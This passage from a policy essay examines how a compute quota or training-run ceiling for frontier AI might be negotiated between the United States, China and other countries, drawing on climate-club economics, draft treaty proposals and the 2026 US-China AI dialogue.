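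China can also retaliate in ways that smaller countries cannot. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. It suspended them weeks later in a truce under which the United States also put off new restrictions. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that in September 2026 the two countries agreed to extend their trade truce by two months beyond 10 November and to cut tariffs on $30 billion of trade. A uniform tariff on Chinese goods would end the truce that both governments were trying to preserve.

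Nordhaus's model suggests China would be a hesitant member even without retaliation. China joined in 63% of the cases with a tariff, and the EU in 83%. China also preferred a carbon price of $14, compared with $28 for the United States, mainly because cutting emissions cost it more. Governments would presumably differ similarly about how tight a compute quota should be.

The regime's members could start without China or include it as a founder. Belfield expects that an international AI agency is more likely to consist of American allies than to include China, because of hostility between the United States and China, China's anger about chip controls, and fears of Chinese espionage. Such a group could start sooner, but it would leave out the country most able to continue frontier training alone and confirm the suspicion that the rules were aimed at China.

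Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China would form the initial Executive Council, each with a veto. This would make it hard for China to call the agreement a plan to contain it. But it would also weaken enforcement between the two, because inspecting a suspicious site requires the consent of the whole council, so either power could block an inspection of its own territory. To compensate, the draft allows both to run their own intelligence and verification programmes, which they would do anyway.

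### The talks between Washington and Beijing

In late 2026 the US and Chinese governments were talking about AI risks but not about a limit on training. At a summit in Beijing in May, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to begin an official dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that the two countries would set up a protocol, particularly to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. The Chinese foreign ministry called on both countries to promote AI's "development and governance", wording that does not suggest a wish to slow down.

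When Xi visited Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold another round of talks in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump wanted to call the subject "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry did not adopt the term but said it respected the American wording, Mint reported.

On 11 November, Bessent described the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. They would also be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents. Nothing in these remarks implied a cap on compute.

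Even the incident channel needs substantial preparation. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said both countries would first need rules requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

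Neither the American nor the Chinese government shows much interest in the bargain that a quota regime would require. VOA reports that Trump does not want to share America's technological lead with China. China has meanwhile promoted its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 and which China would like to base in Shanghai. The Chinese government presents it as a way to spread AI's benefits and give developing countries a greater say. A poorer country that could get models, training and perhaps chips through such an organisation would lose less by staying out of an American-led club.

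The talks could still make a later agreement easier. Scher and colleagues say governments could set up hotlines between American and Chinese officials immediately, and their gradual route to a treaty begins with a joint declaration and limited exchanges of information. It then moves to tracking chips and AI research, which would reveal much more about each country's strength than a warning about a malfunctioning AI system would. The talks had not publicly reached that stage.

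### Who gets the quota

Any country that is behind in AI can object that a quota would keep it behind. The objection is strongest if licensees receive shares in proportion to their past computing. American developers would then get nearly three quarters of the total and Chinese developers about a tenth, judging by where AI computing capacity has gone so far. Sharing by population would give the United States about 4%, China 17% and all other countries 79%. Most of these other countries could not use their shares for frontier training, but they could sell them if the regime allowed trade.

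Belfield expects critics to compare his chip agreement with the NPT, which allows only some countries to have nuclear weapons. About 190 countries still joined the treaty, partly because it promised them peaceful nuclear technology and made it less likely that their neighbours would build a bomb. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons, which shows that an unequal agreement can attract most countries and still fail to attract the few whose membership matters most.

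Members would also have unequal say in decisions. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China could amend the agreement by themselves and would pay the regular budget. Other members could only make recommendations unless the council let them join it. The draft allows for a larger council but leaves its membership to negotiation.

One way to bring outsiders into the regime might be to share the revenue from permits with them. Suppose, for illustration, that the world cap is 10²⁸ FLOP a year and permits cost $100 million per 10²⁶ FLOP. Selling all of them would raise $10 billion a year, or a little over $1 per person worldwide. If the money were divided equally by population, a country of 200 million people would receive about $240 million a year. That could pay for inspectors and some public computing, but would hardly compensate a country that hoped to build its own AI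 industry. A stricter cap would probably raise the price of permits but leave fewer to sell.

Nordhaus raises a different problem with dividing money or quotas, which is that some countries can always gain by agreeing on another division. Suppose three countries share a gain of 300 units from cooperation equally. Two of them can propose to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and the third can then win over one of the two with a better offer. He blames part of the Kyoto Protocol's weakness on this problem, because each country negotiated its own emissions target. He would exempt very poor countries from the club's obligations until their incomes rose, but otherwise leaves payments between members out of his model.

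Members could instead share access to AI. Belfield's agency would have a duty to spread benefits and monitor safety, and Scher and colleagues would let members keep running existing models. Sharing access might be cheaper for the leading countries than paying others to join, since serving more users takes much less compute than training a model. But recipients would depend on companies and governments that could later withdraw access. If recipients could collect enough of a model's answers, developers could also distil the model, which would spread some of the capability the quota was meant to hold back.

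A uniform ceiling on each training run would avoid some of these disputes. Like a carbon price, it gives negotiators one number to agree on instead of a share for every country. It also does less to preserve the current ranking than a quota based on past use, because developers below the ceiling can keep growing until they reach it. China would find a ceiling more acceptable than a permanent tenth of the world's training. American officials who will slow down only if they keep their lead would probably reject a ceiling for the same reason.
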